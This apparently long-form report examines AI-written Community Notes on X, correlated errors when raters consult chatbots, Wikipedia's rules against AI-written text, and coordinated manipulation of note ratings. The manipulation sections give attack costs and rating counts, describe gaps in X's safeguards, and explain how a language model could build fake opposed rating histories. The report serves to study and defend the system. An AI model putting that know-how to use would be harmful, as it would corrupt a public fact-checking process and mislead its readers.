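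Many notes citing the same website is less dangerous than many notes citing the same page, because a mistake in one Reuters article doesn't affect notes that cite Reuters on other subjects. The risk is greatest in the first hours of a story, when only one outlet has published anything and every AI writer finds the same article. The 30 percent figure doesn't measure how often this happens, which would require counting how many notes on the same event cite the same page, or pages that copy one another.

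Reliable outlets may also fail to persuade raters who distrust them. *The New York Times* and Fox News have almost equal counts in the AI list, so AI writers do not cite only one side. Still, AI notes' lead in Li and Bakker's trial shrank or disappeared among raters on the right. Their preference for certain news outlets might be one reason, although the trial did not test this.

### Wikipedia, notes and training data

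Wikipedia receives 5.7 percent of the links in AI notes. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), which audited 131,514 citations in several languages, also found that Wikipedia was the most-cited website, with 4.4 percent. This could create a loop in which a language model writes a false sentence, an editor adds it to Wikipedia, an AI note cites the article, raters approve the note, and a later model learns the error from both the article and the note.

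Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, estimated how much AI text Wikipedia contains. They had a language model revise Wikipedia articles and recorded which words became more common, such as "crucial" and "additionally". They then measured how much more common those words had become in real articles by January 2025, after subtracting the pre-2023 trend. The estimate was about 1 percent in some subject categories. It depends on which words are chosen, and it measures a change in style rather than errors.

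| Step in the loop | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI text enters Wikipedia | About 1% in some categories by January 2025 | Estimated from word use |
| AI notes cite Wikipedia | 3,880 of about 67,700 links | Counted |
| Models learn from Wikipedia | 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020 | Documented for GPT-3; Grok's training data are undisclosed |
| Models learn from notes | X trains CN Grok on Community Notes data | Documented, but not which facts it absorbs |
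| One error passes through every step | No known case | Conjecture |

At these rates, the loop would be small. If 1 percent of the Wikipedia passages behind AI notes came from a language model, that would affect about 39 of the 67,700 links, and most of those passages would presumably be correct. The share of AI text on Wikipedia may have grown since January 2025, but Wikipedia has also restricted it. X also limits the last part of the loop by prohibiting developers from using its posts or programming interface to train foundation models, though X itself can still train on notes.

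There is better evidence that AI systems copy Wikipedia's mistakes. Triedman and Mantzarlis found that Grokipedia's article on an Indian power station reproduced a Wikipedia sentence word for word, including the error "Commissioned on 1996". Grokipedia labeled 56 percent of its articles as adapted from Wikipedia but linked to Wikimedia websites only 445 times in total. Counting links can therefore miss most of a text's dependence on Wikipedia.

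An error could also circulate between notes and Grok directly, without passing through Wikipedia, though nobody has documented a case. In Li and Bakker's trial, 2.6 percent of the human notes, or about 35, cited Grok by linking to its pages on X, compared with 0.4 percent of the AI notes. Some of Grok's answers repeated the claim in the false note about the Boston protest. If a contributor had cited one of those answers in a new note, the original error would have appeared to have a second source.

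## What agreement is worth when raters rely on the same AI

When several raters check a note by asking Grok, one mistake in its answers can affect all their votes. The value of their agreement depends on how many of them follow the same advice and whether different chatbots make the same mistakes.

### The effective number of raters

A rater's error is the difference between the rating they give a note and the rating it deserves. Suppose that errors average out to zero, that every rater's error has the same variance σ², and that any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. If ρ is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if ρ is 1, they always make the same error. When *n* raters judge a note, the error of their average rating has this variance:

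**variance = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

The term nσ² comes from the raters' individual errors. The other term comes from the n(n − 1) ways of pairing one rater with another, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ². An average of *m* independent raters would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent raters who would be as informative as the correlated group:

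**effective number of raters = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]**

With 100 raters and a ρ of 0.1, this is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9.

| Raters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| Upper limit (1/ρ) | none | 10 | 3.3 |

Adding raters soon stops helping. The same variance equals ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n, where the first term comes from error the raters share and the second from their individual errors. Adding raters shrinks the second term toward zero because individual errors cancel out, but it doesn't change the first. The average of 1/ρ independent raters also has variance ρσ², so a crowd with correlation ρ is worth at most 1/ρ independent raters, however large it is.

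The bridging algorithm pulls a note's score toward zero, and this pull weakens as ratings come in, even when the ratings depend on each other. If the correlation between ratings (ρ) is 0.3, the ten or so ratings that a note usually needs for helpful status carry less information than three independent ones.

A minority of raters can cause this. Suppose 30 out of 100 raters copy the same chatbot's verdict and the other 70 judge independently. Averaged over all pairs, ρ is only about 0.09, but the crowd counts as about 10 independent raters, because the chatbot's error enters the average 30 times and doesn't cancel out. With 10 copiers the crowd counts as about 53 raters, and with 50 copiers as about 4. The copiers can be as correlated as a group that coordinates its votes, even if they are honest and have never heard of each other.

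A low effective number doesn't always lead to worse decisions, though, because the formula measures how well errors cancel, not how large they are. If the voters in the jury example all copied a chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time, a group of any size would be right 90 percent of the time. Copying would raise the accuracy of the eleven-person majority from 75 percent but lower that of the 101-person majority from 98 percent.

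### Different models, same mistakes

Raters who use different chatbots would keep some independence if the chatbots made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two public leaderboards. One had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Good models agree on many questions because they are right, so the researchers compared each pair of models only on the questions that both got wrong.

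In the larger group of models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on average, compared with 13 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, the figures were 60 and 33 percent. Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would probably attract people too. Models from the same developer were more likely to make the same mistakes, and so were more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

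Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to grade others. A model tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The effect was larger for models from the same company. The same problem could arise when a rater asks Grok about a note by the Community Writer, which also runs on versions of Grok.

A vote among models doesn't remove shared mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had checked. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model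 had the right answer, but a vote can't identify which one.

The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so it is a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which model is best. But it added disappointingly little. The models averaged about 75 percent, and a majority of 15 independent models at that level would be right about 98 percent of the time. Some of the shared errors came from the test itself. The models had no internet access, and several of the hardest questions depended on a document they hadn't received or a ruling too recent for their training data. A chatbot that can search the web might get those right.

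Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored their answers against the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and no number of similar models could count as more than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

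Choosing models from different companies hardly helped, since their errors correlated at 0.39 on average, compared with 0.44 for models from the same company. Human errors were less correlated. Across three sets of questions, Kohli estimates that ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a ρ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This ρ may be too low, because the annotators' own majority defined the right answer, so any mistake that most of them shared would not be counted.

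Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 fairly small models estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Thirty answers from the same model counted as about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models as about 1.65. When copies of a model received each other's answers and revised their own over several rounds, their disagreement shrank by 93 percent, but their shared error barely changed, so they did not become noticeably more accurate.

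A user who sees only matching answers can't tell whether the advisers reached them independently or repeated one another. The formulas in Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, imply that when five independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time all agree, they are right 98.6 percent of the time. If four of them repeat the fifth, they always agree but are right only 70 percent of the time.

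### Whether people adopt the models' errors

Errors that AI models share affect a human crowd only if people adopt them. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro first asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors correlated at 0.77, so the three models were equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters. Human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier research that Spiro cites. Part of the models' correlation is unavoidable because Spiro measures error by subtracting the outcome from the forecast. For example, two forecasters who both answer 50 percent will make identical errors whether or not the event happens.

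Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts shifted toward the models' predictions, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also shifted toward what eventually happened, as forecasts should when news comes in. Once Spiro accounted for that, the remaining shift toward the models was small and could easily have been chance (p = 0.36). The crowd's forecasts didn't become more uniform either. Its pattern of errors across five topics closely resembled the models' pattern before ChatGPT but not afterward, which suggests that the models had learned biases people already held.

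These results are weak evidence that people resist the models' errors. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro observed. For each question, the "after" measurement was the first forecast recorded after February 1, 2023, when ChatGPT had been out for two months. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Someone rating a note about an unfamiliar drug or a foreign election has more reason to defer.

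In experiments with less specialized groups, people often did follow the advice. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 crowd workers to label excerpts from community conversations by theme. Workers who saw labels suggested by a language model were no faster than the others but felt more confident, and they accepted so many suggestions that the distribution of labels changed. Language models then looked more accurate when graded against these workers' labels than when graded against the labels of unaided workers. Ratings on Community Notes could make AI writers look better in the same way if raters consulted a similar model before voting.

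AI advice can also draw in people who would otherwise have abstained. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports experiments in which participants with access to AI advice almost never withheld an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. They were right less often than people without AI. Paying them for correct answers made them somewhat more careful, but they still abstained far less than people without AI. Volunteers on Community Notes can skip any note they are unsure about. If a chatbot makes them confident enough to rate it instead, the note gains ratings that all rest on the chatbot's answer.

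*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) found that a model's fact-checks could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks affected the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Both results suggest that people pay attention to AI verdicts, so the quality of those verdicts matters.

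People don't always copy the AI, however. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 41,000 judgments from ten datasets, including tests with news headlines and manipulated videos. When the AI contradicted people's judgments, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time if it was right, and kept their own 80 percent of the time if it was wrong. Keeping their own answers preserves their independence, but it also means they often reject correct advice.

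Berger and colleagues compared this with an arrangement in which a person and the AI judge separately, and a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. That arrangement was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, the researchers calculated this by recombining existing judgments rather than running the arrangement live. It also needs more human work, since the AI and the first person disagreed in about a third of cases.

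These results may differ from Schroeder and colleagues' because of what people believed before they saw the advice. Berger and colleagues measured how often people gave up an opinion they already had. The workers in the labeling experiment saw the suggestions along with the text, before settling on an answer, and the task had no single right answer. Raters who already dislike a note may therefore be hard for a chatbot to sway, while those without an opinion may largely adopt its verdict.

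AI help can even lower ρ. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) reports an experiment on diagnosing cancer in which unaided participants were right 67.8 percent of the time and their majority votes 70.5 percent. With AI help during the task, individuals were right 75.5 percent of the time and majority votes 82.6 percent. Voting added about seven points instead of three because the remaining errors were less alike. Many unaided participants may have misread the same cases in the same way, and the AI may have corrected those shared mistakes. AI can therefore make a crowd more or less independent, depending on which shared errors it removes and which it introduces.

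Consulting several AIs offers some protection. In an experiment with 348 people, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people were more accurate with advice from a small panel of AIs than with advice from one, but larger panels brought no further benefit. The effective-number formula predicts such a ceiling, although pressure to conform to a larger panel could also produce one.

### How many people in a crowd use AI

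The closest measurements come from paid survey workers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), researchers gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each of two recruitment platforms and looked for signs that participants had used a language model. They flagged 8 percent of participants on Prolific, which caters to academic research, and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

If everyone flagged had copied the same chatbot's verdict, 100 raters with Prolific's share of flagged people would count as about 64 independent raters, and 100 with Mechanical Turk's share as about 1.4. This is a worst case, because some people use a chatbot only to phrase their own opinions. Survey workers also have a financial incentive to finish quickly, which Community Notes volunteers lack. The gap between the platforms mainly shows that researchers can't assume one rate of AI use for all crowds.

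### Asking Grok instead of the crowd

Since March 7, 2025, X users have been able to get a verdict on a post without rating notes, by tagging Grok in a reply and asking whether the post is true. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which draws on 169,137 such exchanges from the first three months, reports that Grok usually answers in under three minutes. The first helpful note on a post took a median of 21 hours.

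Activity on Community Notes fell after Grok arrived. Indicator describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before the launch to project participation without Grok. Over the next three months, note requests, the number of contributors, notes and ratings were all significantly below this projection. Renault and colleagues also reported a substantial drop in proposed notes. They speculated that people use AI checks as a substitute for Community Notes, but said their study gave no evidence of cause.

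A projection can't establish cause because it attributes every later change to Grok. The United States changed presidents in the three months before the launch, which could have temporarily raised interest in fact-checking. Participation was also declining for other reasons, and Indicator's *Community fact checking on X survived Elon Musk* suggested that Grok might speed up the decline. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025) even describes ratings and active contributors as relatively flat over the two years to November 2025. A two-year chart could hide a dip of a few months, but the comment gives little support to the idea that Grok caused a large and lasting drop.

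Bobek and colleagues tested whether questions to Grok about a post were linked to requests for notes and helpful notes on that post. Of the 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, only 4.9 percent had received a note of any kind. After the researchers accounted for a post's popularity, subject and author, posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to attract note requests or helpful notes. They concluded that the two systems mostly run in parallel. But their data can't rule out that Grok is replacing volunteers' work. A volunteer who loses interest because Grok answers faster stops contributing everywhere, so a comparison among posts where someone has tagged Grok would miss the effect.

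Even without replacing Community Notes, Grok often gives its verdict before raters do. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Only 968 had a visible note when the researchers collected the data, and only 55 of those notes had appeared before the first question to Grok. The median visible note appeared 7.3 hours after that question. Raters therefore often judge a note when Grok has already answered in the same thread. Few are likely to see that answer by chance, since a typical Grok reply had only 44 views in Bobek and colleagues' sample, but any rater can ask Grok again.

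The bridging algorithm might filter out some of the resulting errors. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity, another AI tool on X, were more likely to be Democrats. The two tools agreed on only 52.6 percent of the posts that both had checked. If raters on the right follow Grok and raters on the left follow Perplexity, a mistake made by only one tool would divide raters by viewpoint and the algorithm would discount it, but a mistake made by both would still get through.

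Nobody has yet measured ρ among Community Notes raters who use AI. X publishes the ratings, but they don't show who consulted a chatbot. To measure ρ directly, researchers would need raters willing to report whether they had used AI. They would also need experts to check a sample of notes to establish which ratings were wrong.

Sasahara and colleagues suggest an indirect sign they call a dissent deficit. Independent judges should disagree fairly often even when they are good. If 20 of them are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost always right, but at least two judges will disagree with the rest in about 61 percent of cases. If a crowd splits much less often than its accuracy predicts, even after researchers allow for easy questions, its members' errors probably depend on each other. On Community Notes, researchers could check whether raters with opposing viewpoints have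 agreed unusually often since March 2025, especially on notes that experts later find to be wrong.

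## Coordinated manipulation of note ratings

Raters who consult the same chatbot may give correlated ratings without intending to, but others coordinate deliberately to make a note appear or disappear. The bridging algorithm makes this harder than a simple vote would, since approval from accounts that usually agree adds little to a note's score. A simulation from November 2025 found that 5 to 20 percent of raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. A study of X's historical data, published in July 2026, found that fewer than ten planned ratings could raise up to 10.7 percent of lower-scoring notes above the score needed to appear. Both studies focused on the core algorithm, which X supplements with other safeguards.

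### Viewpoints inferred from votes

The algorithm places Ana and Dev at opposite ends of the spectrum only because they rated past notes differently. If one person ran both accounts and had given them opposite rating records, the algorithm would treat their shared approval of a note as agreement between opponents. Building these records takes more preparation than casting a thousand identical upvotes, but they look like the records of two people who really disagree.

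Andreou and Sirivianos found that most raters gave few ratings, while the most active 1 percent gave 23.1 percent of the total. Estimates of most raters' viewpoints are therefore noisy, and an account doesn't need a long history to resemble an ordinary rater's.

X also publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. This lets outsiders check its decisions and made both studies possible, but it gives manipulators the same information.

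### How few ratings can publish a note

*Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a group could fake agreement across viewpoints. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and a fifth was an intern there. The study used X's public data from January 2025, with 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes, and ran entirely offline without affecting live notes.

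The researchers first confirmed that simulated accounts could acquire a range of rater factors, from about −0.4 to 0.4. For each note less than two weeks old, they then estimated how few extra ratings would lift its note term above 0.40. This table shows the share of notes that needed fewer than ten:

| Note term before manipulation | Rater factors from −0.4 to 0.4 | Rater factors from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
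| Below −0.05 (the study's cutoff for not-helpful status) | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (everything under the bar) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The 10.7 percent figure assumes accounts as far apart as real raters can be. It falls to 7.0 percent for the range the simulated accounts actually reached. "Lower-quality" notes are those scoring in the lower half, so some may have been accurate. Notes that raters had clearly rejected were safe from manipulation, and the most vulnerable notes were already close to publication.

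The analysis also found that, in rare cases, a "not helpful" rating can raise a note's score even when nobody intends to manipulate it. If all of a note's raters have similar viewpoints, the model must estimate how everyone else would rate it. A negative rating from someone further out on the same side can then increase the predicted approval from the center and the other side, although nobody there has rated the note.

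Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one note costs $30.50. Phone plans for ten accounts, at $3 a month each, make up $30, and the labor of casting ten ratings adds 50 cents. The estimate omits the work of building the accounts' records, and X requires accounts to be at least six months old before they can rate. But a group could reuse its accounts on many notes, though the risk of detection would grow.

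The paper also helps settle how strongly the algorithm pulls notes toward zero. This pull limits the effect of a handful of votes. According to the paper, X scales the penalty by the average number of ratings per note. That average was about 69 in this dataset, so a weight of 0.15 is equivalent to adding roughly ten "ghost" ratings of zero. This supports Laprevotte's estimate of nine over the much weaker pull that Andreou and Sirivianos calculated.

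### Removing a note takes fewer votes

Laprevotte ran a similar test in both directions, using his own approximate copy of the core algorithm. He drew 10,000 notes that were waiting for a verdict and 10,000 that the algorithm would publish, then added one rating from each of up to 20 coordinated accounts. These are the results for accounts with an established rating history:

| Coordinated accounts, at most | Waiting notes pushed over the bar | Published notes pushed below it |
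|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 39.9% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 66.4% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 82.9% |
| 20 | 66.5% | 92.6% |

Removing a note is easier than getting one published because many published notes score only slightly above the required 0.40. In Laprevotte's copy, the notes X had published had a median score (the "note term") of 0.416 and a median of 57 ratings. If a note had these values, with nine ghost ratings and a general mean of 0.17, two "not helpful" ratings would lower its score to 0.399, ignoring viewpoints. Under the same assumptions, a note with 57 ratings and a score of 0.24 would need 25 more "helpful" ratings to reach 0.40.

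X makes this somewhat harder, because in some cases a published note loses helpful status only when its score falls below 0.39. In this example, that would take four "not helpful" ratings instead of two. Laprevotte's copy also lacks several of X's safeguards, so his percentages describe the core algorithm, not the odds of success on X.

A few accounts can affect the status of many notes even without manipulation. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*, reran X's published code without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters. Of 152,565 notes with helpful status, 4,587, or 3 percent, lost it. The researchers let old notes change status, which X normally prevents after two weeks, so the effect on X at any one time would be smaller. They also found that the most active tenth of raters were more politically polarized than the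 rest.

### A hostile minority in a simulated crowd

Researchers usually can't say which real notes deserved publication. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* avoids this problem by creating artificial notes and raters with known properties. Each main dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.84 million ratings, distributed among notes and raters much as they are on X. The study ran X's open-source algorithm on these ratings and compared the algorithm's decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

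The coordinated "bad raters" behaved like everyone else, except that they marked down helpful notes with one slant. When they made up about 5 percent of raters, the targeted notes began to do worse than the others. At about 20 percent, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes, while notes with the opposite slant were largely unaffected. Blocking 90 percent of the targeted notes took between 5 and 19 percent of raters, depending on how polarized the crowd was and whose notes people chose to rate. The crowd was most resistant when it wasn't polarized and people rated notes regardless of slant.

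When about 12 percent of raters marked down every note that seemed good enough to publish, no helpful notes appeared, even though these bad raters weren't coordinating.

The algorithm filters out raters who often contradict the eventual outcomes. This works while bad raters are rare, but once there are enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings match those outcomes and the filter stops removing them. In the coordinated case, most of the raters it removed were honest.

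In the study's baseline, which had no bad raters, the algorithm still left 30 to 40 percent of helpful notes unpublished, so manipulation made an existing weakness worse. Manipulation on this scale would also take many accounts. X's data contained about 1.15 million raters in June 2025, and 5 percent of them would be nearly 58,000 accounts.

But someone who wants to block only a few notes doesn't need to infiltrate the whole crowd. The simulated notes averaged 92 ratings, and 5 to 20 percent of that is only about 5 to 18 ratings per note. This is close to the numbers in the other two tests, although their assumptions are quite different:

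| | *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* | Selvam and colleagues | Laprevotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' aim | Block helpful notes with one slant | Mainly to publish a chosen note | Publish or remove a chosen note |
| Attackers' strength | A share of all raters, with no special positions on the spectrum | A few accounts with well-chosen rater factors | Up to 20 accounts |
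| What attackers know | Each note's true helpfulness and slant | X's code and published ratings | How the core algorithm scores the note |
| Safeguards in the test | Filter for unreliable raters | None beyond the core calculation | Minimum numbers of ratings and a limit on the note factor |

None of the tests accounts for how honest raters would react. On X, a bad note that becomes visible attracts new ratings and may soon lose its status. Manipulation that hides good notes may be less likely to be corrected, because hidden notes get less attention.

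### X's population-sample filter

X has other safeguards against coordination. It searches for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in similar ways, and can drop their ratings or recalculate scores without them. It also rescores each note without the most active 0.1 percent of raters, and requires more ratings if the note scores poorly. A note also needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the spectrum, but this does little to stop a group whose accounts already appear on both sides.

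Selvam and colleagues developed the population-sample filter in response to the attack they had studied, and X deployed it before the paper appeared. Contributors can normally choose which notes to rate, so a group can coordinate to rate the same note. X also asks randomly selected contributors for ratings. The filter calculates a second score from these requested ratings alone, and if it differs too much from the ordinary score, X doesn't give the note helpful status.

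Random selection makes it much harder for manipulators to target a particular note. If X asked 1 percent of eligible raters about a note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number into the sample. Under the researchers' cost model, the $30.50 attack would then cost about $3,000. A manipulator would have to control a substantial share of all raters, as in the November simulation, instead of a few well-placed accounts.

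The filter has several gaps:

- It prevents a note from gaining helpful status but doesn't restore one that coordinated raters have pushed below the bar. Removal was the easier attack in Laprevotte's test.
- Many notes have few requested ratings. In two groups of notes that X hadn't published, Laprevotte found that only 5.5 and 28.8 percent had the three or more he needed to judge their quality.
- People decide whether to answer a request, so those who respond may not resemble the whole crowd.
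- A random sample of honest raters can still share a chatbot's mistake.

The evidence for this protection also comes from X. Meta initially built its own system on X's open-source algorithm, according to Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025), but it doesn't give researchers access to its current algorithm or data, so they can't run the same tests there. According to Laprevotte, a March 2026 Oversight Board assessment concluded that Meta's system is too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries.

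### Five accounts in the 2024 UK election

The clearest real case involved fewer accounts than most of the simulated attacks. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election to protect posts by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others connected to the Conservative Party. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

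The group rated 97 percent of the corrective notes on these posts as not helpful. It also wrote notes saying that the posts needed no correction, sometimes with identical text. Across 84 posts, visible notes lost helpful status more often than usual. The group didn't always succeed, and some of its objections were correct. Indicator could not determine who was behind the group, and described its activity as possibly the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of Community Notes.

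The coordination is better established than its effect. Notes on a prime minister's posts attract many partisan raters during an election, and some would have lost their status even without the five accounts. Researchers could test the group's effect by rerunning X's code without its ratings, as Nudo and colleagues did with the most active raters. If the notes kept their status in the rerun, the group's ratings would have caused the loss.

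Other groups coordinate openly, like the Telegram channel that urged its subscribers to vote down the note about Jacqueline Kennedy. Such appeals can bring in many real people with real rating histories, who may be harder to detect than a small group of controlled accounts.

### What AI changes

So far, the documented use of automation is in writing notes, and nobody appears to have reported a network of AI-run accounts that rates them. Indicator's *The top Community Notes contributor is an antivirus startup* traced the most active contributor to Web3 Antivirus, a company that uses an automated process to publish notes on posts promoting cryptocurrency scams. This appears to be the same contributor whose notes linked only to the company's own service. The warnings may be useful, but they show that one business can mass-produce notes from an ordinary contributor account.

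If such networks appear, AI will probably save them the most work in building believable rating histories. A language model could read hundreds of notes and rate them as a consistent conservative or liberal would, which now takes a person many hours. It could also make accounts behave less alike, which would weaken safeguards that look for similar rating patterns. Selvam and colleagues found that even a small model could use a note's text to predict its position on the spectrum fairly well, at almost no cost.

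AI would do less to reduce the other expenses. Phone plans make up $30 of the $30.50 estimate, so automation could save at most the 50 cents of labor. Accounts would still have to be six months old, and X has a public interface for submitting notes but not ratings. Phone verification may therefore limit AI raters more than any test of how human their ratings look.

A language model could also help manipulators hide their coordination by writing different text for each post. The British group reused its text, which made its accounts easier to connect. Someone who submits many notes also needs only one to fall just short of the bar, although X limits this for AI writers through quotas and penalties for rejected notes.

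AI-written notes may be easier to suppress than human ones. The Community Writer withdraws notes that get poor early ratings, so a small group that votes early might remove a note even if its score never reached the rejection threshold. The Deletion Model groups ratings by viewpoint, but this would offer little protection if the manipulators deliberately built opposed rating histories, because their accounts would appear in different groups.

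## Wikipedia's rule against AI-written article text

X lets software write notes and has raters judge them, but English Wikipedia has prohibited editors from using language models to generate or rewrite article text since March 20, 2026, however good the result looks. The main reason is verifiability. Chatbots often write a plausible sentence and cite a real publication that doesn't contain the information, and a volunteer needs far longer to discover this than the chatbot needed to write the sentence.

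### From a cleanup project to a ban

In December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release, the Wikipedia editor Richard Knipel used it to draft an article called "Artwork title". Another editor tried ChatGPT on a different topic and got a decent overview, but with invented citations. Editors debated a ban in 2023 but considered it too harsh because some of them found AI useful.

That December, volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find bad AI text and fix or remove it. One founder told 404 Media, in *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, that they had noticed unnatural writing with clear signs of AI. In the October 2026 *IEEE Spectrum* interview *How Wikipedia's Editors Keep the Online Encyclopedia Human-Written*, co-founder Ellia Lebleu told Eliza Strickland that besides looking for stock phrases, volunteers now also examine editing histories and check whether citations support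 the text. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) summarizes the interview and the project's guides in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*.

In August 2025, editors gave administrators the power to delete some AI-written pages immediately. Until then, most such pages had to go through a discussion that could last a week. One editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that because people could generate bogus content quickly, Wikipedia had to be able to delete it as quickly.

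The new power covers only pages with unmistakable signs that nobody reviewed the chatbot's output. These signs include leftover replies to the user (such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"), strange technical markup, and citations to works that don't exist. Administrators must first rule out innocent explanations, such as a typing error or a dead link. According to 林, neither a single bad citation nor a high detector score is enough. Lebleu called the measure a "band-aid" because many AI-written pages still needed the slower process.

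Wikipedia editors adopted their first general guideline on AI-written text on November 24, 2025 (Willison, 2025). The guideline was that editors should not use language models to generate new articles from scratch, but it did not cover AI text added to existing articles. Many editors regarded it as a placeholder (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Most participants had wanted some rule, but earlier proposals failed because they found the wording either too vague or too rigid (Lebleu, 2026, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, Tech Newsday).

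The March 2026 guideline closed the gap by covering both new and existing articles. Maiberg's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports a vote of 40 to 2 in favor, while another count gives 44 to 2. By then, administrators were spending more and more of their time on complaints about AI text.

### What the rule allows

Editors may use a language model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. A model asked to tidy a paragraph can also change its meaning. For example, if an editor writes that a factory "reduced" its workforce in 1987, the model might change this to "halved". The citation would stay the same, but the source may no longer support the sentence.

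The other exception is translation from another language's Wikipedia, for editors who know the source language well enough to check the result. The risks were known before the vote. According to Data Phoenix, a translation project called OKA had encouraged its members to use chatbots such as Grok and ChatGPT, and editors found that some of the translations had been published with no apparent review. 404 Media reported that AI translations had swapped sources, added unsourced sentences and, in some cases, inserted paragraphs based on unrelated material. OKA's translators then had to meet stricter standards, but the exception remained.

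According to Quartz, writing style alone does not justify action against an editor under the guideline, because some people naturally write like chatbots.

Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted nearly the same rule in May 2026. Its editors may use AI to proofread their own text, and to translate if they know both languages and check the result carefully. InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) adds that they may also use AI for other help, such as searching for reliable sources, and that several other editions have similar rules. One long-time editor says the German edition's policy is as extreme as the English one. Chinese Wikipedia has been slower to organize its cleanup. In October 2026, one of its two cleanup projects was a placeholder page and the other was still in preparation, though this is little evidence of how strict its rules are.

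Wikimedia Commons, the media library that all the language editions share, has a looser rule. It accepts AI-generated files that have a clear educational purpose and don't violate copyright law. This is easier for Commons to allow because an illustration doesn't usually make a series of factual claims that each need a source.

### How much AI text reaches Wikipedia

Estimates of AI text on Wikipedia range from 1 to 20 percent, largely because they measure different things:

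| What the estimate covers | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| New English articles | August 2024 | About 5% |
| New articles and drafts | End of 2025 | About 20% |
| New articles and drafts | Early 2026 | 15–16% |
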